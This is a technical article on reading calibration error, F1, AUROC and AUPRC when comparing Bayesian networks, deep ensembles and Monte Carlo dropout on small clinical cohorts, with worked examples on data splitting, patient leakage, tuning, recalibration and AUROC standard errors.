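# Reading calibration error, F1, AUROC and AUPRC together when comparing uncertainty-aware classifiers on small clinical cohorts

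## The methods, the cohorts and a ten-patient example

A diagnostic classifier takes measurements from a patient, such as a scan or a blood panel, and returns a probability that the patient has some disease. In a neural network, this probability depends on one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining the network on the same patients from a different random start usually produces different weights and a somewhat different probability for the same patient. This variation is greater with a few hundred patients or fewer, because many quite different networks then fit the data about equally well. To account for it, an uncertainty-aware classifier runs several versions of the network, averages their probabilities and adds a score for how uncertain the result is, so that a hospital can, for instance, pass the doubtful cases to a doctor.

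The common families of uncertainty-aware classifiers are Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Researchers often compare them on several cohorts (groups of patients from one place or one study protocol) and report four metrics for each method on each cohort. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measure how well the predicted probabilities separate patients with the disease from patients without it. F1 measures the quality of the yes-or-no decisions made at one cut-off. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. The method that scores best on one metric or cohort is often not the best on another.

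### A comparison on eight cohorts

*iLoRA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains a typical table of this kind. The task is to tell ulcerative colitis from Crohn's disease, the two main forms of inflammatory bowel disease, using the bacteria in a patient's gut. The data are 1,014 samples pooled from eight cohorts, with 710 used for training, 152 for validation and 152 for testing. The underlying large language model, Qwen3-8B, receives a list of bacterial species with their abundances and answers "yes" for ulcerative colitis or "no" for Crohn's. The prediction is the probability of "yes".

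The full breakdown has 224 numbers, one for each combination of seven methods, eight cohorts and four metrics. Below is part of it, next to the result for all test patients together. Bold marks the best of the three families in each group.

| Test patients | Method | ECE (lower is better) | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cohorts | Bayesian network | **0.157** | 0.588 | **0.781** | **0.758** |
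| | Deep ensemble | 0.160 | 0.579 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.276 | **0.634** | 0.743 | 0.712 |
| Lee 2021 | Bayesian network | 0.216 | 0.615 | **0.847** | 0.851 |
| | Deep ensemble | **0.177** | 0.667 | 0.833 | **0.852** |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.217 | **0.800** | 0.764 | 0.837 |
| Franzosa 2019B | Bayesian network | 0.230 | 0.545 | 0.838 | 0.837 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.236 | 0.769 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
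| | Monte Carlo dropout | **0.170** | **0.857** | **0.950** | **0.947** |

On the pooled patients, the Bayesian network looks like the best choice unless F1 matters most. In the Lee cohort, each of the three families is best on at least one metric. In the Franzosa 2019B cohort, dropout is best on every metric, although it is the worst of the three on most pooled metrics. Song and colleagues were promoting their own method, iLoRA, which has the best pooled score of all seven methods on every metric. Yet its AUROC in one cohort is only 0.35, while random guessing would get about 0.5.

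The eight cohorts have 152 test patients in total, an average of 19 each, so some of the pattern in these reversals is surely due to chance. In the Lee cohort, for example, the ensemble leads in AUPRC by 0.001. Some of the pattern may also reflect real differences between methods or hospitals.

### How each family produces a probability

The families have a common ideal, which de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, use to introduce all three. Write $x$ for the patient's data, $D$ for the training patients, $\theta$ for a full set of network weights, and $y=1$ for having the disease. The ideal probability is

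$$p(y=1\mid x,D)=\int p(y=1\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

In words: take every possible network, ask what probability it gives this patient, and weight each answer by how plausible that network is in light of the training data. Nobody can compute this integral for a neural network of useful size. All three families replace it with an average over a limited number $T$ of networks, or "draws", where $p_t$ is the probability from draw number $t$:

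$$\bar p=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t .$$

They differ in where the draws come from.

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, usually a bell curve. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a widely used algorithm for learning these curves, Bayes by Backprop, which belongs to a class of techniques called variational inference. The developer first chooses a prior $p(\theta)$, the curve that each weight has before any data come in. Training then adjusts a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters, so as to make the following quantity as large as possible, with $q$ standing for the learned curves:

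$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rises when networks drawn from the curves give high probability to the diagnoses that the training patients had. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the curves move away from the prior. The first term adds up over patients and the penalty does not, so the choice of prior matters far more in a cohort of eighty than in one of eighty thousand.

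To score a new patient, the program draws a value for each weight from its curve, runs the patient's data through the resulting network, records the probability, and repeats. In *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) liken the trained model to a virtually infinite ensemble of networks. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) compared the same three families on genomic data in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* and used 100 draws, while Song and colleagues used 10.

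De Jong and colleagues describe variational training as typically less stable than ensemble training, though they consider this less of a problem for small models. Saran and colleagues had to train their Bayesian networks for longer than the others, and in one setting one of five random seeds still ended at an accuracy of 0.65 while the other four reached 0.92 to 0.95. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026), a study of skin lesions, training was also unstable and accuracy was low. Poor results for a Bayesian network in a comparison table can therefore come from one failed training run, and a reader who sees only a single seed cannot tell whether this happened.

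Deep ensembles are much simpler. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks of the same design separately, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the training data. Training can reach many different solutions, so the networks give the same patient different probabilities, which the ensemble averages. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default, each trained on all the data. The older practice of bagging trains each network on a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. This made results worse in their experiments, and the loss of data would be serious in a cohort of a hundred patients.

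Studies differ in how they average the networks' outputs, and this difference rarely gets much attention. The original deep ensemble method averages probabilities. Song and colleagues, who used three networks, instead averaged the logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities at its last step. Suppose three networks give a patient probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.50. The mean probability is 0.70, but averaging the logits and then converting gives 0.84, because a very confident network has more influence on the logit scale. Two papers can therefore both report a "deep ensemble" but use predictors with noticeably different calibration.

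Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a long-established way to reduce overfitting by switching off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. Normally, all the units are switched back on for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random, so each run on the same patient gives a slightly different probability, and the average over many runs is the prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the method a theoretical basis by showing that dropout training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related model, the deep Gaussian process.

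Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that reading. They argue that any sensible approximation to the plausibility of networks given the data has to depend on the data, and a dropout rate that the developer fixes in advance does not. They find it more natural to treat dropout as an ensemble whose members share their weights. The dropout rate matters in practice because it largely sets how much the draws differ. Song and colleagues used a rate of 0.05 and five passes per patient. Averaging five nearly identical networks probably gives something close to a single network. The dropout method in their study has a pooled ECE of 0.276, against 0.253 for the same model with ordinary training and no uncertainty method. De Jong and colleagues ask every study to include that plain network as a baseline because its probabilities are often already decent.

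| Family | What changes between draws | Draws in Saran and colleagues | Draws in Song and colleagues | Extra training cost | Extra prediction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (variational) | The value of each weight | 100 | 10 | Large | Large |
| Deep ensemble | The whole network | 10 | 3 | Large | Small |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | 100 | 5 | None | Large |

The cost ratings come from de Jong and colleagues, who recommend deep ensembles followed by recalibration as the default. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also leans towards ensembles, based on tests with artificial data and training sets of varying size. Ensembles did best overall in these tests, and their uncertainty clearly fell as the data grew. Saran and colleagues preferred Bayesian networks because theirs became less confident about classes that were rare in training, while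 their ensembles sometimes became more confident about every class. These preferences rest largely on how the uncertainty scores behave, which the four metrics in the usual table do not measure.

### The probability and the uncertainty score

Suppose two patients each have five draws. The first patient's draws are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the second's are 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Both sets average 0.50, so AUROC, AUPRC, F1 and ECE treat the patients identically. But the networks all give the first patient a probability near 0.50 and differ widely on the second, which a doctor might reasonably want to know.

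The uncertainty score is supposed to carry this information. Saran and colleagues use the standard deviation of the draws, which is 0.014 for the first patient and 0.28 for the second. Another common choice is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the separate draws. Entropy measures unpredictability and is highest at a probability of 0.50. Mutual information is nearly zero for the first patient and about 0.26 bits for the second. Some papers use the entropy of the average probability by itself. De Jong and colleagues point out that with two classes this is equivalent to the class probability, so a study of a yes-or-no diagnosis that reports it as the uncertainty score has not really added a second output.

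*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a study of outcomes after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, ran either 50 dropout passes per patient or an ensemble of ten networks. As is usual, it took the mean of the outputs as the prediction and applied separate measures to the same outputs to calculate each patient's uncertainty.

Testing the uncertainty score requires separate metrics. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) lists several, including the correlation between a patient's uncertainty and the size of the error, and the error rate on the remaining cases as the classifier refers its least certain ones to someone else. It also lists an AUROC that is easy to confuse with the disease AUROC in a table. This one measures how well the uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from right ones, while the disease AUROC measures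 how well the probability separates sick patients from healthy ones. The skin lesion study reports a "confidence AUROC" of 0.877 for Monte Carlo dropout beside accuracy and ECE, but that figure doesn't measure how well the method detects a disease.

A classifier can give well-calibrated probabilities and still give poor uncertainty scores. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, on three artificial two-class datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the neural methods became reliably more uncertain for cases far from the training data, where a warning would help most. They caution against generalising beyond these datasets, but Saran and colleagues found something similar with real cells. All three families identified cell types with high and comparable accuracy, but they ranked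 the cells differently by uncertainty. In the balanced dataset, the dropout ranking had a correlation of 0.12 with the Bayesian network's and −0.12 with the ensemble's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a comparable RNA task, the same correlations were 0.58 and 0.56. The data contain no true value for a prediction's uncertainty, so no one can check which ranking is right.

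So a table of the four metrics compares averaged probabilities. A hospital that wants to use the uncertainty score, say to decide which scans a radiologist reads twice, has to test the score separately.

### Ten patients

The metrics are easier to follow on data small enough to check by hand. A hypothetical test cohort has ten patients, four with the disease and six without. Two methods give these patients the following averaged probabilities.

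| Patient | Has the disease | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | No | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 6 | No | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 7 | No | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 8 | No | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 9 | No | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 10 | No | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The prevalence, the share of patients with the disease, is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

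To turn probabilities into decisions, someone has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, method B flags patients 1, 2, 3 and 5, and every patient falls into one of four cells:

| Method B, cut-off 0.5 | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (0.5 or higher) | 3 true positives | 1 false positive |
| Not flagged (below 0.5) | 1 false negative | 5 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease whom the method flags, here also 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. They are equal because B makes one mistake of each kind. If the cohort included more healthy patients of the same sort, some of them would be false positives, so precision would tend to fall, while recall would not change. Both also depend on which diagnosis counts as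 "positive". Song and colleagues use ulcerative colitis, and their F1 values would be different if they used Crohn's disease instead.

Method A gives no patient a probability above 0.48, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it flags nobody and misses all four patients with the disease. It has still learned something about them, since it gives its three highest probabilities to patients 1, 2 and 3.

A has good discrimination, meaning that it gives patients with the disease higher probabilities than patients without it. Halving all of A's probabilities would leave its discrimination unchanged, because discrimination depends only on their order. It would change A's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated method, about 30% of the patients who get a probability of 30% turn out to have the disease. A method can also have calibration without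 discrimination. If it gave all ten patients 0.40, it would match the cohort's prevalence exactly but be of no use for telling one patient from another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also separate calibration from accuracy, noting that a network can have either without the other.

Calibration is also harder to observe. A patient either has the disease or does not, so we can't tell from a single case whether a predicted probability of 0.30 was right. Grefsrud and colleagues define perfect calibration as a match between the predicted probability and the frequency of the outcome in an infinite run of similar cases, which no test set can confirm. In practice, researchers group patients with similar predicted probabilities and compare each group's average prediction with the fraction who have the disease. With only ten or nineteen patients, these groups are tiny.

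On these ten patients, method A has the better AUROC and AUPRC, while method B has the better ECE and the better F1 at a cut-off of 0.5.

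## Splitting the patients, tuning the methods and recalibrating fairly

A careless split of the patients can raise an AUROC by 0.2, while the best and worst of the three families differ by only 0.04 in Song and colleagues' pooled results. Researchers comparing methods should therefore write down the splits, the tuning rules and the recalibration procedure before computing any metric. Someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a reasonable argument for the split or dropout rate that favours one method.

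### Four ways to split a cohort

| Scheme | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single held-out split | Trains on some patients and tests once on the rest | How good is this trained model on patients like these? |
| Repeated cross-validation | Divides the cohort into, say, five folds, tests on each after training on the other four, then starts again with a new division | How good is this training method, on average, with this many patients? |
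| Nested cross-validation | Does the same, and chooses the settings by a second cross-validation inside each training set | How good is the method when its tuning counts as part of it? |
| Leaving out one cohort | Trains on all cohorts except one and tests on that one | How well does the method work at a hospital that supplied no training patients? |

A single split is cheap and, in a small cohort, very noisy. If 40% of 100 patients have the disease, a 20% test set contains about eight of them. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of an average over $K$ random splits as

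$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{1}{K}\sigma^2+\frac{K-1}{K}\tau,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score from one split and $\tau$ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, which reuse the same patients. More splits shrink the first term towards zero. The second approaches $\tau$, and only new patients can reduce that. There is still a lot to gain before reaching this floor. On real image and text data, 20 splits made the estimate as steady as a single test set up to 11 times larger. In a simulation with 200 splits, the equivalent figure was about 5 for a simple linear model and 10 for a small neural network.

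Ordinary cross-validation overestimates performance if the researcher also uses it to pick the settings, because the best of 32 configurations usually owes a little of its score to luck. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* found this optimism in samples of up to about 100. Adding an outer loop that isn't used to choose the settings removes much of the optimism, as *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* found in simulations.

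None of this shows much about how a classifier would perform at a new hospital. Song and colleagues pooled their eight cohorts before splitting, so their results for each cohort describe new patients at hospitals that had probably supplied training patients too. Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, trained classifiers on one of four ultrasound datasets and tested them on another. This is a harder test than leaving out one cohort because the training set is smaller. The mean AUROC was 0.801 within a dataset and 0.719 across datasets.

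### Keeping each patient on one side

Many cohorts contain several records per patient, such as repeated voice recordings or dozens of patches from one scan. If one patient's records end up in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured this effect on 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. When they split the recordings at random, a penalised logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.892. When they kept each person's recordings together and changed nothing else, the AUROC fell to 0.693.

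*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows that a classifier can get a diagnosis right by identifying the person. In brain recordings from a study of depression, the AUROC was 0.9996 when the recording segments were split at random and 0.939 when they were split by person. The researchers then trained a classifier only to tell the people apart and looked up the diagnosis of each person it predicted, which separated depressed from healthy people perfectly. The effect was smaller in *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, where 67 of 478 lung cancer patients had image patches in both the training and test sets, and splitting by patient lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89.

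The same rule applies to any step that uses the diagnoses. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also had blood samples from 59 people, with 22,277 gene measurements each. The AUROC was 0.998 when they chose the 50 measurements most strongly related to the disease before splitting the data, but 0.711 when they chose them separately within each training set. Filtering the measurements by their variance, which ignores the diagnoses, did no harm.

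GroupKFold, a common tool for keeping each patient's records in the same fold, assigns patients to folds by their number of records, so shuffling the rows and running it again gives the same folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled their voice data ten times and got the same split every time. They then switched to StratifiedGroupKFold with its shuffle option on and got ten different splits.

### Shared splits and separate seeds

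All methods need the same splits. In *Development and validation of a cytokine-driven predictive model for COVID-19 severity*, the AUROC of a single model ranged from 0.657 to 1.00 across ten folds, so two equally good methods could look very different if each had its own folds. On shared folds, a hard group of patients tends to lower both methods' scores, so the difference between them varies less.

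Deep learning papers often keep one split and retrain from several random seeds. Eve and colleagues separate the error in a split's score into one part that depends on which patients are in the test set and another that depends on the training run. Averaging ten runs divides the training-run part by ten but leaves the patient part unchanged.

Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, retrained a dropout network from five seeds and reported an accuracy of 93.07% (95% interval 92.75% to 93.39%). That interval reflects only the variation between seeds. The test set had 150 patients, and chance differences in which patients were sampled add an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way.

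Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, varied both the data split and the random seed. They compared eleven methods on 22 datasets of drug-like molecules. They divided each dataset into five folds in ten different ways and used five seeds per fold, which gave 250 scores per method and dataset. With only five scores, one full cross-validation came closer to the final ranking than five seeds on one fold. Varying the seed still matters for a method whose training sometimes fails, as it did for Saran and colleagues' Bayesian network. Using a new seed for every split covers both sources of variation without adding training runs.

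### Averaging over folds or pooling the predictions

After cross-validation, every patient has a prediction, but different networks made them. The researcher can compute a metric in each fold and average the results, or pool the predictions and compute it once. For accuracy with equal folds, the answer is the same. For F1 it can be very different, as in this four-fold example from Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*:

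| Fold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 38% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Total | 14 | 19 | 1 | 58% |

The average of the four F1 values is 69%. Averaging precision and recall first and then combining them gives 73%, and computing F1 from the total counts gives 58%. In Forman and Scholz's simulations, only the total-count method was almost free of bias, so it is the best choice of the three.

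They give the opposite advice for AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. In another of their examples, AUROC averaged 92% across the four folds but was 80% when the folds were pooled. Pooling compares scores from different networks, and one network may score all patients higher than another does.

Averaging also has a drawback, because it never compares patients in different folds. If patients 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 of the ten-patient cohort form one fold and the other five form a second, method A gives every sick patient a higher probability than every healthy one in the same fold, so the average AUROC is 1. Pooling the ten patients gives 0.92, because patient 4, who is sick, has a probability of 0.30, while patients 5 and 6, who are healthy, have 0.35 and 0.32. The two misranked pairs are real mistakes if one network made all the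 predictions, but they may only reflect a difference in scale if each fold had its own network. Averaging uses 12 of the 24 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, and it uses fewer with more folds.

Leave-one-out cross-validation tests on one patient at a time, so the researcher has to pool the predictions, which can give absurd results. In the ten-patient cohort, 3 of the remaining 9 patients are sick (33%) when a sick patient is left out, and 4 of 9 (44%) when a healthy one is. A model that has learned nothing and just predicts the prevalence in its training set will therefore give every sick patient 0.33 and every healthy patient 0.44, for a pooled AUROC of zero.

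Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found a mean AUROC of 0.23 for logistic regression on random data, where a fair test gives 0.5. The bias was worst for strongly regularised models, whose predictions stay close to the prevalence. Dropout and a Bayesian prior are both forms of regularisation, so leave-one-out cross-validation may put models that use them at a disadvantage. Giving every training set the same prevalence, for instance by also removing one random patient of the opposite class, corrects the bias. On published clinical data the correction was small, in one case from 0.817 to 0.833. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions* also found little difference between pooling and averaging in preliminary experiments, so the choice probably matters most when the signal is weak.

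A fold with only two or three sick patients is a problem under any rule. If there are two, each determines half of the fold's AUROC. The easiest fix is to use fewer folds. Splitting fifteen sick patients across ten folds puts only one or two in each, while three folds would have five each. The researcher should also give each fold the same share of sick patients (stratify) and repeat the split many times.

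*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes another option, which holds out one sick and one healthy patient at a time and compares only those two. With 15 sick and 45 healthy patients, this takes 675 rounds of training, or 3,375 networks for an ensemble of five.

The results should include every fold, even the awkward ones. In another of Forman and Scholz's examples, the classifier flagged nobody in one fold. The average F1 was 67% with that fold counted as zero and 89% without it, while F1 calculated from the total counts across folds was 77%. For ECE, a fold of fifteen patients is usually too small to sort into bins, so pooling the folds within each repeat makes more sense. However, probabilities that are too high in one fold can then cancel out ones that are too low in another.

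In repeated cross-validation, each patient gets one prediction per repeat. The metrics should be computed separately for each repeat, because averaging each patient's predictions first would turn a single network into an ensemble and spoil the comparison with real ensembles.

### Equal tuning

A comparison is unfair if the researcher tries fifty versions of one method and only one version of the others. Fredsgaard and colleagues tried 32 configurations each of a plain neural network and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and selected a configuration for each by five-fold cross-validation inside each training set. Using a single inner fold led to the same choice as using all five less than 20% of the time. They reused the plain network's settings for their dropout networks, ensembles and other neural methods, which keeps the networks comparable but may not suit every method.

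The dropout rate shows how much can depend on one setting. Keerthana and Hussain tested Monte Carlo dropout at four rates:

| Dropout rate | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.33% | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 93.33% | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 93.33% | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 93.33% | 0.138 |

Tuning for accuracy gives no basis for choosing between these rates, although the ECE is six times higher at the bottom of the table than at the top. A better criterion is log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the patient's actual diagnosis. Log loss penalises both poor discrimination and poor calibration.

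For a Bayesian network, the search should also include the width of the prior. The number of networks in an ensemble depends mostly on the available compute, but it should be the same for every ensemble compared, because an ensemble of three, as in Song and colleagues' study, may perform worse than an ensemble of ten.

A full search is practical for small networks on tabular data, but not for an eight-billion-parameter language model. Ten repeats of five outer folds, with five inner folds and 32 configurations, require 8,000 training runs. Keerthana and Hussain's network trained in about half a second on an ordinary processor, so the whole search would take a little over an hour.

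### Fitting the recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's predicted probability $p$ with a simple function fitted on data from patients used for neither training nor testing. The two simplest versions work on the logit, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

The researcher picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss on the recalibration patients. A value above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5, which helps an overconfident network, and a value below 1 pushes them away from it. Changing $T$ cannot move a probability across 0.5, so method A would still flag nobody at that cut-off.

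Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, replaces $z/T$ with $az+b$ and fits $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression. The offset $b$ can correct probabilities that are consistently too low. As an illustration, fitting on the ten patients themselves would raise method A's probabilities for patients 1, 2 and 3 above 0.8.

Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula for the curve. It sorts the patients by predicted probability and starts from their outcomes, 0 or 1. Wherever a higher prediction has a lower outcome than the one before it, the method merges the neighbours and gives them their average. For method B, it turns the three lowest predictions into 0, the four from 0.20 to 0.60 into 0.25, and the three highest into 1. Based on those three highest patients, a later patient with a prediction of 0.75 would get a 100% probability of disease.

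Isotonic regression needs the most data, and a common rule of thumb is about a thousand patients. Temperature scaling needs the least, but Wang tried it only when there were at least 40 validation images, including 10 of each class. Within a single dataset, 44 of 80 runs met this condition, and the others kept their original probabilities. Logistic recalibration needs more data than temperature scaling but less than isotonic regression. With 40 patients, 16 of them sick, the 95% interval for the true prevalence runs from about 26% to 55%, which leaves $b$ very uncertain.

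A small cohort has few patients to spare for recalibration. Fredsgaard and colleagues set aside about 20% of each training set. In a cohort of 100 with five folds, that is 16 patients, far fewer than Wang's minimum, and setting aside 40 would halve the training set. The alternative is to collect the held-out predictions from the inner cross-validation, fit $T$ on those, and retrain on all the training patients. No patients have to be set aside, but the correction then comes from networks trained on slightly less data than the final one.

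Every method should get the same treatment. For an ensemble or a dropout network, Fredsgaard and colleagues average the probabilities and then recalibrate the average. Results from before and after recalibration are both worth reporting, partly because the gain can be small. In Wang's study, temperature scaling lowered mean ECE from 0.180 to 0.150 across datasets, but only from 0.187 to 0.183 within datasets.

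### Simple baselines

De Jong and colleagues' plain network is one necessary baseline, and the comparison also needs methods that are not neural networks. Keerthana and Hussain had 1,000 records with twelve measurements each, such as haemoglobin and sweat chloride, and five diagnostic groups. In cross-validation, their network was 94.3% accurate, against 95.5% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 95.3% for a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest boundary between groups. On the 150 test patients, Monte Carlo dropout at their main rate of 0.3 had the worst ECE of all:

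| Method | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.024 | 0.350 |
| Network, dropout off at prediction | 0.050 | 0.445 |
| Logistic regression | 0.052 | 0.366 |
| Random forest | 0.060 | 0.738 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.066 | 0.461 |
| Network, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.076 | 0.370 |

This does not prove that dropout is worse. Nobody tuned any of the methods, the records may be synthetic, and Keerthana and Hussain call their own significance test invalid because it treats overlapping folds as independent. Dropout clearly improved the network's log loss. At a rate of 0.1, its ECE of 0.022 would have been the best in the table, but picking that rate now would mean tuning on the test patients. Logistic regression does about as well as the network on these data, but without the baselines, a reader would have seen only a network with 93% accuracy and an ECE below 0.08, and would have had no reason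 to doubt that it was worth the extra effort.

Simple methods do not always perform best. On Fredsgaard and colleagues' molecules, LightGBM had the best probabilities on more datasets than any other method, but it did badly on several, and an ensemble of dropout networks had the best average rank. An even simpler baseline gives everyone the same prediction. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, their average error for new patients was 9.12 points, compared with 8.91 for predicting the training average for everyone.

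### Signs of a flawed design

Some flaws are visible in the published paper. These should make a reader suspicious:

- The paper counts images or recordings but never says how many patients are in each split.
- The AUROC is close to 1 with a few dozen patients and thousands of measurements per patient.
- The AUROC is far below 0.5 in a leave-one-out analysis.
- The error bars come from random seeds on one split.
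- The new method has carefully chosen settings, while its competitors have defaults.
- Only some of the methods went through recalibration.

Even a perfect split cannot remove the bias introduced by recruiting patients and healthy people separately. In the blood data that Datta and Miranda Soberanis used, file names showed two waves of recruitment, one with 18 patients and 18 healthy people and the other with 22 patients and one healthy person. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by detecting which wave a person came from. To test whether the waves differed in some way unrelated to the disease, they tried to predict the wave from the blood measurements among patients alone, and the AUROC was 0.906. Within the balanced wave, the diagnosis was still predictable, with an AUROC of 0.838, but with only 36 people the 95% interval ran from 0.626 to 1.

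## Computing and reading AUROC and AUPRC with few positive patients

An AUROC from a few dozen patients normally has an interval about as wide as the one in the blood data, and one patient's place in the ranking can produce a visible gap between two methods. In the ten-patient cohort, which is an extreme case, methods A and B give the same ranking except that A puts patient 4, who is sick, just above patient 7, who is healthy, and B does the reverse.

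### Counting pairs

AUROC compares every sick patient with every healthy one. With $n_1$ sick and $n_0$ healthy patients,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{sick}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{healthy}}S(p_i,p_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the sick patient has the higher probability, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The ten patients form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Under both methods, patients 1, 2 and 3 outrank all six healthy patients, which makes 18 correct pairs. Patient 4 outranks four healthy patients under A and three under B. A therefore gets 22 of 24 pairs right (0.917) and B gets 21 (0.875).

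AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients that the method flags) at every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists why this area equals the share of correctly ranked pairs. Their example used 109 CT scans that one reader had rated from 1 to 5, which gave 2,958 pairs of an abnormal and a normal scan. Each of the 310 pairs with tied ratings counted as half a correct pair, and the AUROC was 0.893.

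Published AUROCs can also be read as counts of correctly ranked pairs. In Song and colleagues' results for the Lee cohort, the AUROCs of 0.847, 0.833 and 0.764 match 61, 60 and 55 correctly ranked pairs out of 72. The cohort probably has eight test patients with one disease and nine with the other, so the Bayesian network leads the ensemble by one pair.

AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so temperature scaling never changes it. Isotonic regression can change it by creating ties. When fitted on the ten patients themselves, it gave patient 4 and the healthy patients 5, 6 and 7 the same probability under method B. This turned three wrongly ranked pairs into ties and raised B's AUROC from 0.875 to 0.938, above A's, although the network itself had not changed.

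### The standard error of an AUROC

Each patient appears in many pairs, so 675 pairs carry much less information than 675 separate observations. Hanley and McNeil gave a standard error that allows for this. Writing $A$ for the AUROC,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random sick patients both outrank a random healthy one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random sick patient outranks two random healthy ones. The usual shortcut, which assumes exponentially distributed scores, is

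$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.80 from 15 sick and 45 healthy patients, $Q_1=0.667$, $Q_2=0.711$ and $A^2=0.64$, so the numerator is 0.16 + 14 × 0.0267 + 44 × 0.0711 = 3.66. Dividing by 15 × 45 = 675 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.074. The 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.074, or roughly 0.66 to 0.94, so the classifier could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

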